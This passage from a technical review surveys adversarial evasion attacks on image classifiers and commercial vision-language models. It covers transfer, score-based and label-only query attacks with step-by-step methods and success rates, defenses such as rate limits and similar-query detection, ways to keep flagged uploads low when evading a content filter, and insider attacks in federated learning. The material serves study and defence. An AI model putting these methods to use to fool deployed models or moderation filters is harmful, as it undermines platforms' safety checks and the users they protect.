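The benefit of such methods depends on how hard the target is to fool. Fenaux and colleagues compared AutoAttack, which is designed only to fool the model it runs on, with Admix, which blends small amounts of other pictures into the image while computing gradients. Undefended ImageNet models misclassified 24.22% of images without an attack, 51.23% under transferred AutoAttack and 71.09% under Admix. Both attacks caused error rates above 96% in undefended CIFAR-10 models, so Admix had no advantage there. Against defended ImageNet models, Admix with an undefended substitute raised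 the error rate by about two percentage points.

### Untargeted and targeted transfer

Untargeted attacks transfer much more easily than targeted ones because they can succeed even if the substitute and the target model give the example different wrong labels. For a targeted attack to transfer, the direction towards the chosen class must be similar in both models.

*SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that its method made Claude 3.5, a commercial model, misdescribe an image 67% of the time, but produced the wrong description the attacker chose only 26% of the time. For M-Attack, the method of Li and colleagues, the figures were 52% and 7%.

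An untargeted attack can still produce predictable errors. In the MetaMind experiment, the classifier labeled most of the strongly perturbed digits as fours or eights. At a perturbation budget of 0.25, it labeled 89% of the threes as eights, although the attacker hadn't chosen that label.

### Closed vision-language models

Recent research on transfer often targets commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. Their weights are secret and their training data largely unknown, so these tests are closer to a real attacker's situation than tests between two ImageNet classifiers. Because these models have no fixed list of labels, the attacker picks a source image and a target image, and tries to make the model describe the source as if it were the target.

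The substitutes are usually open image encoders such as CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker perturbs the source image until its embedding is close to that of the target image in several encoders at once. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a perturbed picture of a panda as a dog.

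Li and colleagues used three CLIP encoders as substitutes in their method, M-Attack, and reported targeted success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in tests with 100 images. Zhao and colleagues updated the method as M-Attack-V2 and tested it on newer models. The targeted success rate rose from 40% with M-Attack to 61% with M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

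The broadest comparison comes from Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack matches the embedding of the whole image and also the features of groups of patches, while randomly changing brightness and color balance. It takes 300 steps on five substitutes, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255. Each commercial model describes the perturbed image and the target image in at most 25 words, and GPT-4o scores how similar the two descriptions are. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counts as a success. The researchers used the same 1,000 image pairs for every model, and tested the newer model in each family in August 2026:

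| Model | M-Attack-V2 | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

The newer GPT and Claude models resisted both attacks somewhat better than their predecessors, but the newer Gemini model did slightly worse. The stronger attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time on each of these models. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, had rates of 55.7% and 59.6%. Newer models therefore remain vulnerable, although an old attack can become much less effective. M-Attack had a success rate above 90% on GPT-4o in its original paper, but only 21.9% on GPT-5.4 when Jia and colleagues ran it.

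Processing the image before it reaches the model helped only partly. On 100 image pairs and six commercial models, the attack of Jia and colleagues succeeded 85.5% of the time on average. JPEG compression reduced this to 80.3%, a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood reduced it to 60.5%, and a learned purification method reduced it to 58.7%.

All of these results concern wrong descriptions of images. The budget of 16/255 is also four times the standard one for ImageNet classifiers, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the models would resist smaller changes.

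### Flaws in evaluation

Tests can make transfer look easier than it is by giving the attacker unrealistic advantages. According to Fenaux and colleagues, attackers in such studies typically use substitutes trained on the same dataset as the target. Shared training data probably help align the models' gradients, but the digit experiments suggest that attacks can transfer without them. Demontis and colleagues' attacks transferred between models trained on separate datasets. In the MetaMind attack, replacing the standard digits with the researchers' own handwriting reduced success by only 5.5 percentage points. But digits from any source look much alike, so this may not hold for more varied images.

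A poor choice of substitute can weaken an attack. Fenaux and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks used only undefended substitutes, even against defended targets. Among the nine attacks they tested, the largest increase in the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models was 4.61 percentage points with undefended substitutes and 17.19 with defended ones. When they tried ten defended substitutes of different strengths, they found no clear relationship between a substitute's robustness and how well the attacks transferred.

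Researchers may also tune an attack using the target models' answers, which a pure transfer attacker wouldn't have. Jia and colleagues chose three of their attack's settings by comparing success rates on the same six commercial models they used for the main comparison. This probably had a modest effect on their results, since average success varied only between 79.3% and 85.5% when they changed the number of patch groups. Their August tests are better evidence because they used models that weren't involved in the tuning. The average success rate there was 66.7%, compared with 75.0% on the original six, but part of that difference may come from the models themselves.

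Small samples can shift the results even more. On the same six models, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded on 85.5% of 100 image pairs but 75.0% of 1,000. The success rates of M-Attack-V2 and a third attack also fell by about ten points on the larger set. Since all three fell by a similar amount, the 100 pairs were probably easier. Other figures from 100 images, such as M-Attack's rate of above 90%, could be off by as much.

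Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare because the same attack may be run with different substitutes. *DarkLLM* (2026) ran M-Attack with a single substitute and measured 65% on GPT-4o, well below the original result with three. Jia and colleagues gave almost every attack the same five substitutes, which is fair in one sense, but Zhao and colleagues had selected the substitutes for M-Attack-V2 as part of the method. This may help explain why M-Attack-V2 reached 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol in Zhao and colleagues' tests and only 32.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol in Jia and colleagues' later comparison. The difference therefore doesn't show that the newer model is easier to fool.

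## Attacks that only query the model

An attacker who can query the target can change an input slightly, see how the output changes, and use this to decide what to try next, without relying on transfer. The number of queries needed depends heavily on what the target returns. Morimoto and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence in its predictions, from decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label.

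### Estimating the gradient from scores

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, replaced the gradient in the Carlini-Wagner attack with an estimate from queries. If $L$ is the attacker's loss, the slope for input value $i$ is approximately

$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ changes only that value and $h$ is a small number. The original attack uses logits, which most services hide. ZOO uses the logarithms of the returned probabilities instead. This loses nothing, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits.

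Given the input $(0.3, 0.2)$, the two-feature classifier with weights $(2, -1)$ returns a probability of about 0.60 for "positive", which the attacker converts back into a score of 0.4. Raising and lowering the first value by 0.01 gives scores of 0.42 and 0.38, so the slope is $0.04/0.02 = 2$. Doing the same to the second value gives 0.39 and 0.41, a slope of −1, so these four queries recover the score's gradient exactly.

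This method takes two queries per input value, so one gradient costs 6,144 queries for a color image of 32 by 32 pixels and 301,056 for one of 224 by 224. An attack with 100 gradient steps on the larger image would need about 30 million queries. ZOO avoids computing whole gradients:

1. Pick 128 input values at random.
2. Query the model twice for each value to estimate its slope, which takes 256 queries.
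3. Adjust those 128 values to lower the loss, and leave the rest alone.
4. Repeat. Once the label is wrong, keep going to shrink the perturbation.

For large photographs, ZOO also searches for a perturbation of only 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit the image. On 150 ImageNet photographs, it fooled the Inception-v3 network 88.9% of the time, with up to 384,000 queries per photograph. Its perturbations had an average $L_2$ norm of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the white-box attack. Targeted attacks can take far more queries. Making the network classify a bagel as a grand piano took about 3.9 million.

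On CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded in 100% of untargeted and 96.8% of targeted attacks. FGSM examples transferred from a substitute model, trained on labels from the target model, succeeded in 76.1% of untargeted and 11.5% of targeted attacks.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used random directions instead of single pixels. Their method, NES (natural evolution strategies), works as follows for a targeted attack:

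1. Draw $n$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$, each changing every input value by a random Gaussian amount.
2. For each direction, query the model at $x + \sigma u_i$ and $x - \sigma u_i$, where $\sigma$ is a small number.
3. Weight each direction by the resulting change in the target class's probability $P$, and average:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[P(x + \sigma u_i) - P(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i.$$

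4. Take a PGD step with $\hat g$ in place of the gradient, and repeat with new directions.

The estimate from $n$ directions is noisy. If the model is roughly linear near $x$ and the image has $d$ values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$. With 50 directions and 3,072 values, this is 0.13. A step along the estimate makes about 13% of the progress of an equally long step along the true gradient, but needs 100 queries instead of 6,144. The errors in successive estimates are mostly unrelated, so they partly cancel over many steps while the progress adds up.

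NES made Inception-v3 output a randomly chosen wrong class for 99.2% of images with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. The median attack took 11,550 queries. Estimating one full gradient of the same network by finite differences would have taken 536,406 queries.

### Searching without a gradient

Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, does not estimate them either. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built it on random search, which tries a change and keeps it if it helps. The $L_\infty$ version has five steps:

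1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each color channel of each stripe by the full budget $\epsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide and the last ones about 3.
3. Set the perturbation inside the square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, with one random sign for each color channel.
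4. Query the model. Keep the change if it reduces the right class's lead over the best wrong class, and undo it otherwise.
5. Stop when the label is wrong or the queries run out.

The method saves queries by ruling out most perturbations in advance. The best $L_\infty$ perturbation of a linear model changes every input value by the full $\epsilon$, so only the signs are unknown. Squares suit convolutional networks because each filter processes a small patch of neighboring pixels, and a square covers the whole patch at more filter positions than any other shape with the same number of pixels.

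On a ResNet-50, the attack needed 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and using a single sign for each color channel reduced it to 73. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks.

Random search can also find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. One digit classifier, adversarially trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, classified 36.0% of images correctly under PGD with 100 restarts and an $L_2$ budget of 2.5. A single run of Square Attack reduced this to 2.4%, so the classifier's apparent robustness was mostly due to gradient masking.

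### Attacks that see only labels

When the model returns only a label, an attacker learns from small changes to the input only near the decision boundary, where they can alter that label. Label-only attacks therefore start with a large perturbation that already causes misclassification and reduce it.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack:

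1. Start from an image that the model labels wrongly, such as random noise. For a targeted attack, start from a picture of the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, staying at the same distance from the original image. Query the model, and undo the step if the label is no longer wrong.
3. Move slightly towards the original. Query again, and undo the move if it crosses the boundary.
4. Adjust the step sizes. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label, so a much lower share means that the steps are too long.
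5. Stop when the attack can move towards the original only by negligible amounts.

On a ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as those of Carlini-Wagner, but needed about 1.2 million forward passes per image. Carlini-Wagner needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. The Boundary Attack can stop much earlier if the perturbation only has to be hard to see.

Gradient masking does little to stop the Boundary Attack, because masking leaves the decision boundary in place. Brendel and colleagues tested this on defensive distillation, which stopped FGSM completely but barely increased the perturbation that the Boundary Attack needed on digit images.

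The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected step. HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses both kinds of answer to estimate which way the boundary faces:

1. Start from a wrongly labeled image and use binary search to find the boundary between it and the original.
2. From the boundary point $x_t$, try $B$ small random steps $\delta u_b$. Record $\phi_b = 1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is right.
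3. Average the directions, $\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \phi_b u_b$, to estimate the direction that leads most directly into the wrongly labeled region.
4. Move in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong.
5. Return to step 1 from the new point, and use more random directions each time.

Suppose an attacker wants to change the label of $(0.3, 0.2)$ on the two-feature classifier and starts from $(0, 0.8)$, which the classifier labels "negative". The binary search tests points 50%, 25%, 37.5% and 31.25% of the way from the original to the starting point. The classifier labels them negative, positive, negative and positive, so the boundary lies between 31.25% and 37.5%. The attacker keeps the wrongly labeled point, $(0.1875, 0.425)$, which is 0.25 from the original under $L_2$, compared with 0.67 for the starting point. The attacker then averages over many random directions and gets roughly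 $(-2, 1)$, the opposite of the weights, thereby estimating the direction of the gradient without seeing a score.

After 5,000 queries per image on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median $L_2$ perturbation was 2.30, compared with 31.95 for the Boundary Attack. Targeted attacks needed much larger perturbations. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median was 10.95 for targeted attacks and 0.84 for untargeted ones.

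### Published query counts

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) measured how many queries several label-only attacks needed on a ResNet-50. These included RayS, which searches over the signs of an $L_\infty$ perturbation and flips them in rectangular blocks. The last four rows of the table show the number of queries at which the median perturbation reached the stated size, so the success rate is 50% by definition.

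| Attack | Feedback | Goal | Size of perturbation | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | All scores | Untargeted | Average $L_2$ of 1.20 | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
| NES | All scores | Targeted | $L_\infty \le 0.05$ | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| NES, adapted | Top score only | Targeted | $L_\infty \le 0.05$ | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| NES, adapted | Label only | Targeted | $L_\infty \le 0.05$ | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
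| Square Attack | All scores | Untargeted | $L_\infty \le 0.05$ | 24 (median), 197 (mean) | 99.7% |
| Boundary Attack | Label only | Untargeted | $L_2$ of 10 | 4,555 | 50% |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | Untargeted | $L_2$ of 10 | 1,752 | 50% |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | Untargeted | $L_\infty$ of 8/255 | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | Label only | Untargeted | $L_\infty$ of 8/255 | 328 | 50% |

All these figures are for ImageNet, and the first five rows are for Inception-v3. NES had to produce a particular wrong label, so the gap between it and Square Attack is larger than the real improvement. Bandits, which came after NES and also estimates gradients, is a fairer comparison. In untargeted attacks on the same network with the same budget, Bandits averaged 957 queries and Square Attack averaged 197.

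Even results for the same attack can differ. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reported a median of 31.95 for the Boundary Attack after 5,000 queries, while Debenedetti and colleagues reached 10 with 4,555. Both teams attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but the later team used improved settings and different images. Tuning can therefore matter as much as the choice of algorithm, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that a new method beats older ones, such as the claim in *ADBA* (2024) to outperform four label-only attacks on six networks.

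### Combining a substitute with a few queries

An attacker can use a substitute to choose which perturbations to try, and use queries to correct the substitute's mistakes. The substitute with weights $(2, 1)$ gave the perturbation $(-0.15, -0.15)$, which left the target's score at 0.25. After seeing this fail in one query, the attacker can reverse the second change. The new score is −0.05, so the attack succeeds with two queries.

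An image has too many values for an attacker to test the sign for each one, but the attacker can search only along the gradients of substitute models. Measuring the target's slope along the gradients of ten substitutes takes 20 queries, compared with 301,056 for measuring it along every value in a 224 by 224 image. The attacker then combines the ten gradients according to the measured slopes. This works only to the extent that the target's gradient is close to some combination of the substitutes' gradients.

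The Biased Boundary Attack is a label-only attack that uses the gradient of a substitute model to steer the random steps of the Boundary Attack. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note that it needs far fewer queries but depends on transfer from the substitute. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that comparisons of query counts leave out the computation needed to train the substitutes, which is large for ImageNet. An attacker who can download a suitable model avoids most of that computation.

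### Defenses against repeated queries

**Returning less information.** In the NES results, hiding all scores except the highest multiplied the median number of queries by about 4, and hiding every score multiplied it by more than 200. Without scores, the attacker has to estimate how secure a label is by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the model still returns that label.

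Later attacks have removed much of this protection. RayS needs only a few hundred label queries for an untargeted attack. Targeted attacks still take many queries. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median $L_\infty$ perturbation was 0.091 after 20,000 queries, well above the limit of 0.05 that NES met using full scores. Hiding scores is therefore more useful against targeted attacks than untargeted ones.

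The input format can also limit what the attacker learns. ZOO changes a value by 0.0001, about a fortieth of one brightness step, so an 8-bit image file would round the change away. Debenedetti and colleagues had a similar problem when they attacked a commercial detector, because their usual binary search distinguished changes smaller than one brightness step. An attacker can make larger changes, as Square Attack does, but label-only attacks then measure the distance to the boundary less precisely and may end with larger perturbations.

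**Rate limits and prices.** Chen, Jordan and Wainwright cite a limit of 1,800 requests per minute on Google's image-recognition service. At that rate, the median full-score NES attack, with 11,550 queries, takes about six minutes, and the median label-only version, with 2.7 million, takes 25 hours. At 1,000 queries per day, they would take 12 days and more than seven years, but an attack that needs 328 queries would still finish on the first day. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues cite a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for another service, at which the full-score attack would cost about $28 per image and the label-only attack about $6,500. Attackers can get around limits by spreading queries over several accounts, or reduce the number they need by starting with a substitute model. Strict limits also affect customers who have many images to process.

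**Detecting similar queries.** The attacks above all send many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users seldom do. A service can detect this pattern without having to identify any single image as adversarial. It can store a compact fingerprint of each recent query, compare new queries with the stored ones, and block an account that sends too many close matches.

An attacker can try to evade detection by using several accounts, waiting between queries, or making the queries look less alike, for example by cropping or shifting the image. If the images are cropped differently, however, the answers give the attacker less information about the boundary near the original. Looser matching catches more of these disguised queries but also flags more harmless users, such as someone uploading a burst of photographs or frames from a video. Detection does not help against a pure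 transfer attack, which may need only one query.

### When failed queries are costly

Most query counts treat every query as equally expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for systems that filter harmful content. Uploading a harmless picture to a social network costs almost nothing, but a picture that the filter catches may get the account suspended. They therefore write the attacker's cost as

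$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts the queries that the filter catches and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of each one. By this measure, the standard attacks do badly. HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries included 953 with the label that the attacker was trying to avoid, and RayS's 328 included 244.

Binary search is one cause of flagged queries, since about half of its queries land on the flagged side of the boundary. To locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between two images, binary search takes about 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged. The attacker could instead start from the safe image and move towards the original in tiny steps until a query is flagged. This takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. Searching first in large steps and then in small ones takes at most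 about 63 queries, two of them flagged.

| Search | Queries | Flagged | Cost if a flag costs 100 queries | Cost if a flag costs 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 10 | 5 | 510 | 5,010 |
| Two-stage | 63 | 2 | 263 | 2,063 |
| One step at a time | 1,000 | 1 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks around such searches. Their version of RayS cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 at a perturbation size of 8/255, but made about two to three times as many queries overall. The trade-off was much worse for HopSkipJump under $L_2$, where flagged queries fell by a factor of at most 1.8 and unflagged ones rose at least 350-fold. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such attacks give unflagged queries no weight and can send millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. It argues for attacks that can adapt to any relative weighting of the two.

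The figures for the commercial detector of nudity and adult content are the most realistic. On 200 images, the modified RayS needed 79 flagged queries to reach a median perturbation of 32/255, compared with 172 for the original. Changes of that size are noticeable. If a platform closed an account after ten flagged uploads, even the modified attack would need about eight accounts for a typical image.

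## Federated clients that hold the model, or one like it

To compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $\nabla_w \ell(x, y; w)$, a client needs the model's architecture and current weights. In FedAvg, the server sends it the weights at the start of each round. With these, the client can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \ell(x, y; w)$, which PGD and other white-box attacks follow. Any FedAvg client can therefore mount a white-box attack without stealing the model or querying it. It can do this on its own machine after training, where neither the server nor the other clients can observe it.

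### Why secure aggregation doesn't help

Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single update. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose client A's update to a weight is −0.2, client B's is 0.4, and they agree on 7.3. A sends 7.1 and B sends −6.9. The server adds these and gets 0.2, the correct total, but neither message reveals the update behind it.

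This protects clients from a curious server, which might otherwise work out training examples from an update. But the protocol covers only the upload. In the next round, the server sends the new global weights to the clients in readable form because they need them to train. Differential privacy adds random noise to the updates to hide any one client's influence, but it doesn't hide the model from clients either. The noise becomes part of the model, and the attacker receives the same noisy weights as everyone else.

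The attacker's copy of the model may be out of date, and some researchers call this "stale white-box" access. A phone in a network of hundreds of millions might take part in only one round of training. A hospital in a group of ten would normally take part in every round, so its copy would stay recent.

An attacker can still fool the released model using an old copy. Suppose the two-feature classifier had weights $(1.8, -0.7)$ when the attacker received it and $(2, -1)$ when the operator released it. The weights have the same signs in both versions, so FGSM gives the same perturbation, and the released model's score for $(0.3, 0.2)$ still falls from 0.4 to −0.05. In a deep network the two gradients would match less closely, so a client with an old copy is in effect making a transfer attack from an unusually good substitute.

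### What each party can see

The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into participants, servers and outsiders. Outsiders include people who intercept messages and people who use the finished service. The table below separates these two groups and applies the roles to evasion attacks on a FedAvg model.

| Party | Global weights | Other clients' updates | Position for an evasion attack |
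|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Yes, in each round it joins | No | White-box, possibly with an older version |
| Server | Yes, every version | Yes, unless secure aggregation hides them | White-box |
| Eavesdropper on the network | Only if the messages are unencrypted | Only if the messages are unencrypted and unmasked | White-box if the broadcast is readable |
| End user of a hosted service | No | No | Black-box |
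| End user with the model on their own device | The final version, if they can extract it | No | White-box after extraction, black-box before |

One person can have several of these roles. For example, a client is often also an end user. A client can give the weights to someone who never took part in training. When thousands of clients hold the model, an outsider has to compromise only one device to obtain it.

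### Attackers inside and outside the federation

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) studies clients who attack one another at prediction time. For example, a spammer might join the training of a shared spam filter, follow the protocol, and then use their copy of the filter to write messages that get past other people's filters. Defenses that look for malicious updates during training would not detect the spammer.

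The attacker's knowledge of the victim's model depends on how the clients train:

| Attacker | FedAvg | Personalized federated learning | Local training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (takes part) | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
| External (doesn't take part) | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box |

Under FedAvg, all clients use the same weights. Under purely local training, clients share no weights, so an attacking client has to use its own model as a substitute for the victim's. Kim and colleagues call this black-box, although the attacker in their experiments has the same architecture and task as the victim. An external attacker must train a separate substitute in either case.

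How close the gray-box attacker's model is to the victim's depends on the method of personalization. Kim and colleagues used FedEM, which assumes that every client's data are a mixture of a few underlying distributions, three in their experiments. The clients jointly train one component model for each distribution, and each client learns its own mixing weights $\pi_{c,m}$. Client $c$ then classifies with

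$$h_c(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{3} \pi_{c,m}\, h_m(x), \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{3} \pi_{c,m} = 1.$$

The server averages each of the three component models across clients and returns the results, so an attacker has all three. The attacker doesn't know the victim's three mixing weights, but these must sum to 1, so only two numbers are unknown. This is much closer to white-box access than the label "gray-box" suggests.

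A linear example with two components shows how an attacker could use this knowledge. Let the components have weights $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. An attacker who mixes them equally has a model with weights $(1, -1)$, while a victim who gives the first component only 20% has $(-0.2, -1)$. To lower the score, the attacker runs FGSM on their own model, which reduces the first feature and raises the second. This lowers the victim's score by $0.8\epsilon$, compared with $1.2\epsilon$ for a white-box attack. But the attacker can see that the components agree on the second feature and disagree only on the first. If the attacker makes two versions of the input, both with the second feature raised but one with the first raised and the other with it reduced, one of them will match the white-box attack.

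### Results without a defense

Kim and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients and trained MobileNetV2, a compact image network, in each of the three ways. Every client attacked every other client with 10 steps of PGD, a step size of 0.01 and an $L_2$ budget of 4.5. For the external attack, the researchers used a separately trained model. They also tested CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, a set of real and fake news articles, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. These are the average accuracies without adversarial training, which both this paper and the one by Xiong and colleagues test as a defense:

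| Dataset | Training | No attack | Internal attack | External attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Personalized | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| CelebA | FedAvg | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| CelebA | Personalized | 81% | 13% | 26% |
| CelebA | Local | 61% | 37% | 34% |
| Fake News | FedAvg | 61% | 0% | 25% |
| Fake News | Personalized | 76% | 26% | 48% |
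| Fake News | Local | 79% | 23% | 48% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 31% | 1% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Personalized | 34% | 3% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Local | 29% | 4% | 2% |

The zeros for FedAvg are expected from a white-box attack on any undefended network. They come from the attacker having the weights, and don't show that federated training makes a model inherently weaker.

Against FedAvg, an attacker who took part in the training had an advantage over an external attacker of only 2 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 13 on CelebA and 25 on Fake News. The external attacker was unusually well equipped, because Kim and colleagues trained its substitute model with FedAvg too, and the only difference they mention is the random seed. A real outsider would probably have less suitable data and might not know the architecture, so the insider's advantage could be larger in practice.

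The Fake News results are harder to apply to real attacks. The classifier's input is an embedding of the article produced by BERT, a language model, and the attack changes the numbers in that embedding. A real attacker would have to find words that produce the same change.

Kim and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 results as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Which method is best for a client then depends on how often it receives adversarial inputs. If a share $a$ of its inputs are adversarial examples from other clients, its overall accuracy is roughly

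- $93(1-a)$ percent under FedAvg,
- $76(1-a) + 13a$ percent under personalized learning,
- $38(1-a) + 33a$ percent under local training.

FedAvg is the most accurate method until about 57% of inputs are adversarial. Personalized learning is the most accurate from there to about 66%, and local training only above that. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a spam filter if a single malicious message can do great harm, but for most other uses these figures are a weak reason to give up FedAvg.

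### Why local models look robust

The locally trained CIFAR-10 models lost at most 5 percentage points of accuracy under attack, but their accuracy was only 38% before it. A classifier that always answers "cat" would also score 38% if 38% of the images were cats, and no perturbation could lower its accuracy. Local models trained on a few classes may behave somewhat like this.

Measurements of the distance between the models are consistent with this explanation. Kim and colleagues took the direction of an adversarial example made for one model and measured how far a correctly classified input could move in that direction before each of two models changed its label. The difference between these distances averaged 0 under FedAvg, 4.5 under personalized learning and 24.0 under local training. The models' gradients were also least aligned under local training. A difference of 24 means that one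 of the distances is at least 24, more than five times the attack's budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, moving a CIFAR-10 image that far is equivalent to changing every value by about 0.43. A model that still gives the same label after such a change has very little sensitivity to changes in that direction.

Even the 5-point drop may not come from the perturbation. The researchers used the victim's own images to measure accuracy without an attack, but the internal attack perturbed the attacker's images. If the attacker has many truck images and the victim has hardly any, the victim's local model would probably do worse on the attacker's images even without a perturbation.

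The pattern is also inconsistent. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of local models fell from 29% to 4% under internal attack, so they had almost no robustness. On CelebA, *Grey-Box Defense for Personalized Federated Learning*, a 2022 poster by Kim, Madaan and colleagues, reported 19% for local models under internal attack, while the 2023 paper reported 37%. Both tests used 40 clients, the same number of steps and the same budget. The two sources' figures for FedAvg and personalized learning differed by no more than a percentage point.

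These results also do not show how local models would fare against an attacker who had their weights. The internal-attacker experiments test only whether perturbations transfer, and a white-box attack would probably do much more damage.

### The size of the budget

Kim and colleagues don't state the scale of the pixel values, so the size of their perturbations is unclear. If the values run from 0 to 1, the $L_2$ budget of 4.5 is about 2.6 times the largest $L_2$ change that a limit of 8/255 per value permits on a CIFAR-10 image, which is $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. A perturbation that used the full budget and was spread evenly would change every value by about 21 brightness steps.

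But researchers often standardize images before training by subtracting each color channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.2 for CIFAR-10. If the team did this, 4.5 corresponds to about 0.9 on the ordinary scale, roughly half of what 8/255 permits. The instructions for the team's code, *pFedDef v1*, attribute the data handling to the FedEM project but don't give the scale either.

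A large perturbation budget would help explain why the external attack did so well on CIFAR-10. A transferred perturbation raises the victim model's loss less than a white-box one of the same size, but with enough budget it can still push the input across the decision boundary. At a smaller budget, the gap between insiders and outsiders would probably be wider.

### Personalization and several attackers

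The 13% accuracy of personalized CIFAR-10 models probably overstates their robustness to insiders, because each attacker used only their own mixture of the three components. Kim and colleagues also had several clients, each with data from a different underlying distribution, cooperate by averaging their perturbations for the same input. These attacks on undefended personalized models succeeded more often as more clients took part. A single attacker who has all three components might be able to mount a similar attack alone.

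The protection also depends on how much the clients' data differ. In the experiments, when the data were more alike, personalized models were less accurate and less robust to internal attacks.

Clients can personalize a FedAvg model more simply by continuing to train their copy on their own data. In the same experiments, each round of this local tuning made internal attacks less successful, but accuracy on unaltered images eventually fell as the models overfitted. The attacker still has the model the victim started from, which is likely to be a good substitute if the victim has tuned its copy only a little.

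*Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning* reports that common personalized methods are more vulnerable to transfer attacks than centralized training. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, which compare personalized methods with FedAvg. Personalization gives an insider less information than FedAvg does, but a company that trains a model centrally and keeps it on its own servers doesn't have to give anyone a related model.

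### Linking transfer to the clients' data

Under FedAvg, differences between clients' data don't protect any client against adversarial examples, because all clients end up with the same weights. These differences can matter if each client adjusts the weights to its own data before making predictions. Xiong and colleagues (August 2026) tried to prove how much they matter in that case.

Xiong and colleagues study FedProx, a variant of FedAvg in which each client minimizes its average loss plus a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w - w^t\|^2$ for moving away from the global weights $w^t$. The attacker is a current or former client who uses their own local model as the substitute. They consider this more realistic than attacks on the training process, where studies often assume the attacker controls 10% to 25% of clients. In an app with a billion users, that would be at least 100 million people, whereas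 an evasion attack needs only one client.

FedProx still broadcasts a single global model, so a victim who uses that model faces a white-box attacker. The theorem concerns victims who instead use the version they last trained on their own data.

Let $w_A$ and $w_V$ be the attacker's and victim's weights, and let $x'$ be an adversarial example that works on the attacker's model. Xiong and colleagues measure transfer by the gap between the two losses,

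$$\big|\ell(x', y; w_A) - \ell(x', y; w_V)\big|.$$

The attacker's loss on $x'$ is high, so a small gap means that the victim's loss is high too. The proof bounds this gap in four steps:

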